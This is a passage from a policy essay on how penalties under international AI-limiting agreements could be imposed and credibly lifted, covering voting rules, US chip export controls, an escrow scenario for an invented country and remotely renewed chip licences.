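This would be fairly easy to fix. Article III already lets the head of the technical body tighten the limits in an emergency, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Penalties could have a similar expiry date. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the source of parts of Article XI, lets its members suspend a violator's rights until it takes the steps needed to comply.

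The voting rules are a bigger problem. The Council acts by consensus, so a finding against the United States or China would apparently need the accused government's consent. For any other state, both governments would have to agree to impose a penalty and, as far as the draft specifies, agree again to end it. Either could keep a compliant state under penalty by withholding consent, as the United States could with Iraq's oil embargo. The draft cites the pressure on Iraq as a precedent for Protective Actions, but does not mention that Iraq got no relief after it disarmed.

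The Council can also only "call for" sanctions, which each member would then impose under its own laws. If Congress wrote the American sanctions into a statute, a Council vote would not lift them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six ways to check compliance, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. An appendix on ambiguous evidence lists increasingly severe responses:

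1. Ask the suspected state for clarification.
2. Investigate particular sites, organisations or people more closely.
3. Use more intrusive checks, up to reading the state's code.
4. In extreme cases, demand that it switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation.
5. Apply part of a penalty, or apply a penalty with some probability, so that a state cannot cheat through a series of ambiguous violations.

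The shutdown is supposed to last as long as the investigation, but the appendix sets no time limit on the investigation and no terms for ending a partial penalty. These omissions are understandable in a report about verification. But the missing time limit could matter more to an innocent state than anything else on the list, because its data centres might stay shut down for as long as a rival kept finding new questions to ask.

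Other proposals have further ways to stop dangerous training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes letting a network of national safety institutes pause a project if they judge its risks unacceptable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes enforcement measures that include seizing illicit chips and fining data centres.

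Lifting a violator's penalties is a separate question from relaxing the limits on everyone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses the second question, recommending a fixed period after which a new organisation would set conditions for safe development. Those conditions might take decades to meet. If a violator's penalties lasted until then, it would have no reason to behave well, because good conduct could not bring about the scientific progress needed to end them. The penalties should end when the violator returns to the limits that bind everyone else.

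### Why assurance is harder with AI

Inspectors could weigh the enriched uranium that Iran shipped abroad, but they would have a harder time confirming that a state had given up a trained model. The model is a computer file, so the state could delete it in front of them and keep a hidden copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fit on a two-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues price at $90. The state also could not return what its engineers learned from training the model.

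A clean inspection therefore proves little. Suppose an enforcer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a violator has hidden a copy, and inspectors would find a hidden copy 40 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that a copy exists falls only to about 20 per cent. An honest state could do nothing more to lower that figure, and an enforcer could cite it indefinitely.

A hidden copy of an AI model is less useful than a hidden bomb because running it takes chips, though perhaps not many. Scher and colleagues give the memory of 16 H100s as 1,280 gigabytes, which would hold a trillion-weight model compressed to one byte per weight. A state could therefore run the copy on hardware left unmonitored under the draft agreement, but not at the scale a large economy or army would want.

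Relief would also strengthen the target in the field the agreement restricts. Ending a chip embargo gives a government the equipment for another forbidden training run, whereas relief from an oil embargo gives it money it might spend on weapons.

Delay could harm the target more than in most of the earlier cases. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months and notes that the fastest construction of a leading data centre took around four months. The European Union waited five years for a ruling in the beef dispute. If AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year, chips that arrive five years late are worth about 17 per cent of their original value. The harm also depends on how well the agreement works. If it holds back the most advanced systems, a state without new chips falls behind more slowly.

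The United States and China would be enforcers, possible violators and rivals at the same time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which the American government races to build advanced AI and has to stay ahead of other countries. The paper lists credible promises of non-aggression and ways of sharing the benefits among the open questions about how rivals could move from threats of sabotage to an agreement.

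Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on controls built into AI chips, offer a simple model of when such a rival would keep to an agreement. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Winning an unrestricted race is worth W, the race ends in catastrophe for both sides with probability c, and the side that defects first otherwise wins with probability p. Defection does not pay as long as

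W × (1 − c) × p < 1

With W at 1.5 and c at 10 per cent, a state should defect only if it puts its chance of winning above 74 per cent. If W is 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, and a government that is already ahead might well think its chance is higher than that.

The model covers open defection, but an enforcer could gain some of the same advantage more safely by keeping a penalty in place too long. The enforcer would pull ahead because its rival would stay short of chips, and it would avoid the risk c because the limits on training would remain in force. Fear of catastrophe may therefore do more to stop governments from racing than to make them lift penalties on time.

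On the other hand, either of the two powers might be accused next, so both have an interest in a record of prompt relief. That interest is weak if neither expects to be punished under the agreement. Finke assumes that the great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### American controls on chips for China

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. These controls are the closest existing analogue to a chip penalty under an AI agreement, and they show some of the pressures an enforcer would face. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the controls aim to limit Chinese companies' ability to get the computing power for leading AI models, for both military and civilian uses. China could satisfy that aim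 only by having less advanced AI. The aim resembles the later American policy of keeping Iraq weak.

The rules have nevertheless changed often. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher 2025) reports that the Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025. Three months later it allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits.

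Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", so the records do not show that China received any.

The Commerce Department tightened the controls again on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to about 760 H100s or more. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. It formally repeals most of the January 2025 system. The rule took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19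 January 2027.

No change in how China develops AI seems likely to end these controls. The new data-centre rule covers any customer that has its headquarters, or whose parent company has its headquarters, in a country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese laboratory would therefore still be covered even if it kept every training run below an agreed limit. The five additional countries are somewhat more able to influence whether their controls end, because the department said it included them over the risk of diversion, and they can try to stop smuggling.

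China might win looser rules by offering something other than limits on its AI. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the November tightening came as President Trump prepared for talks with Xi Jinping. The US government has reversed itself so often that it may do so again as part of a wider bargain. But then China would learn that trade concessions bring relief, and it would still have no reason to limit its AI. Restrictions on the same chips would still reflect military worries, commercial rivalry and general bargaining, which is what Pauly means by entangled demands.

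Washington has never promised to lift the controls in return for limits on training, so this is not evidence that it breaks its promises about AI. The approvals also suggest that it wants both to sell chips and to stay ahead, and that these aims compete. American chip companies could lobby for relief, as exporters did when the Jackson–Vanik amendment threatened their trade with Russia.

The controls would still complicate any agreement. A treaty penalty that cuts off chip imports takes nothing from a state that already cannot buy advanced chips, so the agreement would first have to give compliant members a reliable supply. When the penalty ended, each supplier would also have to relax its own export controls to the same extent. Otherwise the state could still be unable to import chips after the treaty body declared the penalty over.

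Companies might hesitate even then. Data centres that already provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements. A cloud company whose past business had been questioned by officials would probably be slow to take back a customer from a country that had just come off a penalty list.

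### An illustration: a training run above the limit

Suppose that Marenia, the invented country from earlier sections, has joined an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. It makes no AI chips and imports 100,000 a year for its monitored data centres. Inspectors discover that one of these ran a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit, and the other members stop selling chips to Marenia. Their order contains these terms:

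1. **Written conditions.** Marenia must delete the model, hand over the records of the run, open all its data centres and let inspectors interview the staff.
2. **An outside finding.** A panel of specialists from countries without leading AI companies decides whether Marenia has met the conditions. No government can veto its finding.
3. **A deadline.** The panel decides within 60 days of Marenia's claim to have complied. If it does not, the first release goes ahead.
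4. **Staged release from escrow.** Marenia keeps paying for its chips during the ban, and a custodian in another country stores them. Once the panel has found compliance or missed its deadline, the custodian releases a quarter of them every three months.
5. **Expiry.** The ban lapses after a year unless the panel finds Marenia still in breach and the members vote to renew it.

The table shows how these terms would work if the enforcer wants to keep its lead and if Marenia has hidden a copy of the model.

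| Term | What the enforcer might do | What Marenia might do | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written conditions | Demand proof that no copy exists | Meet every condition and keep the copy | List only steps that inspectors can check, and monitor what runs on Marenia's chips |
| Outside finding | Produce secret intelligence on the last day | Give the panel false records | Set a cut-off date for accusations, and compare the records with the chips' power use |
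| Deadline | Bury the panel in questions | Keep inspectors out until time runs out | Let only the panel stop the clock, and only for refused access |
| Staged release | Start a new dispute before each delivery | Behave until the last delivery | Stop a delivery only if the panel finds a new breach |
| Expiry | Press allies to renew the ban | Use the copy while it waits | Let the panel extend the ban briefly if Marenia blocks inspections |

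The hidden copy is the hardest problem. If Marenia had to prove that it had no copy, it would have almost no chance of relief even after complying, so it might as well keep one. South Africa's nuclear planners reasoned similarly about punishment they expected to suffer anyway. The order should therefore let Marenia surrender a copy during the first 60 days without additional penalty. If inspectors found a copy later, Marenia would forfeit all the chips still in escrow.

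How well that threat works depends on the timing of the releases. Say that each quarter of the chips is worth 10 to Marenia, and that inspectors have a 15 per cent chance of finding a hidden copy before each release. If Marenia surrenders the copy, it gets chips worth 40. If it keeps the copy, it gets chips worth about 27 on average, because the releases stop if inspectors find the copy. It will therefore surrender the copy only if keeping it is worth less than about 13.

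Holding all the chips until the final release would raise that threshold to about 19, but would leave Marenia with nothing if the enforcer broke its promise in the eleventh month. Strengthening the threat against cheating this way makes the promise of relief riskier, which is Pauly's assurance dilemma again. Better inspections avoid this trade-off. With quarterly releases and a 30 per cent chance of discovering cheating before each one, the threshold rises to about 22.

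Escrow works less well for chips than for money because chips become outdated in storage. The custodian could instead install them in its own monitored data centre and rent computing time to Marenia. Relief could then begin on the day of the panel's finding, and the custodian could quickly cut off access if inspectors found another breach. Marenia would value this less than having the chips at home, so this arrangement would suit the first instalment of relief better than the last.

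The custodian would also need to be legally free to hand over the chips. The American rule of November 2026 covers re-exports and later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. Under a rule like this, a custodian in Singapore might need US permission to hand over chips that Marenia had already paid for. The United States would have to grant that permission when the escrow began, in a form that officials could not easily withdraw.

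Like any sanction with an expiry date, the ban gives Marenia some reason to wait it out instead of complying. Going a year without new chips is a setback in a fast-moving field, which discourages waiting, but it is less of a deterrent for a government that already has a better model than the limit allows. That is another reason to link the ban's renewal to a finding of breach.

These terms suit a country that imports its chips and has no seat on the Council. They would be much less effective against the United States, home to Nvidia, or China, which has its own chip industry. To penalise either country, an agreement would need some power over chips that are already running.

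### Licences that renew themselves

A hardware licence could let enforcers impose and lift penalties remotely. Aarne and Petrie describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip that lets the chip work only while it has a valid operating licence, a short digital message signed with a secret key. If no new licence arrives before the old one expires, the chip locks. To penalise a state, the key holders would stop signing licences for its chips. To give relief, they would send a new licence, which takes seconds and needs no shipment.

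Licences could also renew automatically. Every three months, if monitoring equipment showed that a data centre had stayed within the training limits, a computer would issue the next licence without an official's approval. An enforcer can withhold relief from ordinary sanctions by doing nothing, but here it would have to override the system, perhaps in full view of the other members.

That would bind the enforcer only if it could not change the software by itself. In one design by Aarne and Petrie, the chips accept new rules only if every participating power has signed them, so a new president could not rewrite the rules alone. The rules also expire, for example after three months. If the powers could not agree on an update, one signature might be enough to extend the old rules, so no single government could shut everything down by refusing to sign. But a government could then secretly extend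 the old rules for its own data centres after agreeing to stricter ones.

Whether licences work better as a threat or as a promise depends on who holds the keys and how many holders must sign. Suppose three parties hold keys to a state's chips. Every three months, each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing to sign if the state is compliant and an 80 per cent chance if it is in violation. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

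| Signatures needed to keep the chips running | Chance that a compliant state's chips lock within a year | Chance that a violator's chips lock at the next renewal |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 46% | 99% |
| Any two | 3% | 90% |
| Any one | 0.05% | 51% |

Requiring two signatures looks like the best compromise in this example, but real governments do not decide independently. Two allies could agree to refuse, which would lock a compliant state's chips. Aarne and Petrie raise the same worry about a design in which two of three powers would have to sign any extension of the current rules. For operating licences, they suggest letting any one of several major states sign, so that a chip would lock only if all of them refused. This protects a compliant state very well, but a major state with a key could license its own chips after breaking the rules.

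Barring states from signing for themselves would solve that problem, but if only the United States and China held keys, each would depend entirely on its main rival. A third key should therefore go to someone else, such as a group of smaller states acting together. If China were accused, its chips would keep running as long as either the United States or the smaller states signed. This would prevent the United States from locking the chips alone to protect its lead, without letting China license itself. The smaller states would have to resist pressure from both powers, which they may not be able to do.

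An enforcer that holds a signing key could also sign a year's worth of licences on the day it imposed a penalty and leave them with a custodian, who would release them as inspectors reported compliance. The enforcer could not undo the signatures, and unlike chips in a warehouse, the licences would not become outdated. It could withhold relief only by updating the chips to reject those licences, so updates would have to require the other parties' consent as well.

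A lock can also be limited to certain chips or uses. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if a government sent some chips to a secret site and claimed they had been lost in transit, enforcers could refuse licences to those chips alone and leave the country's other data centres running. They also suggest permanent permission for some uses, such as running models already judged safe. Hospitals and power grids that relied on those models could then keep operating during a dispute, and no enforcer could threaten them.

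Scher and colleagues mention a cruder option, switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres if one withdrew from the treaty. These might deter withdrawal, but they would be a poor penalty for a correctable violation, because the enforcer could not turn the chips back on after the state complied.

None of these locks is ready for use between rival powers. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chip-based checks until researchers make substantial progress, and Aarne and Petrie warn that existing commercial designs are probably not secure enough. A country that designs the lock might also build in a secret way to lock the chip. Two rival groups of states could each supply a processor and have the chip work only when both processors agreed, but a hidden flaw in either processor could still lock the chip.

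Even a perfect lock would cover only the chips that had it. An enforcer could honour every licence and still refuse to sell newer chips, spare parts or chipmaking machines, so the agreement would need separate terms for future sales. Buyers would also have to accept hardware that foreigners could switch off. A more reliable switch would make a state that doubted the promise of relief more eager to build its own chips without one.
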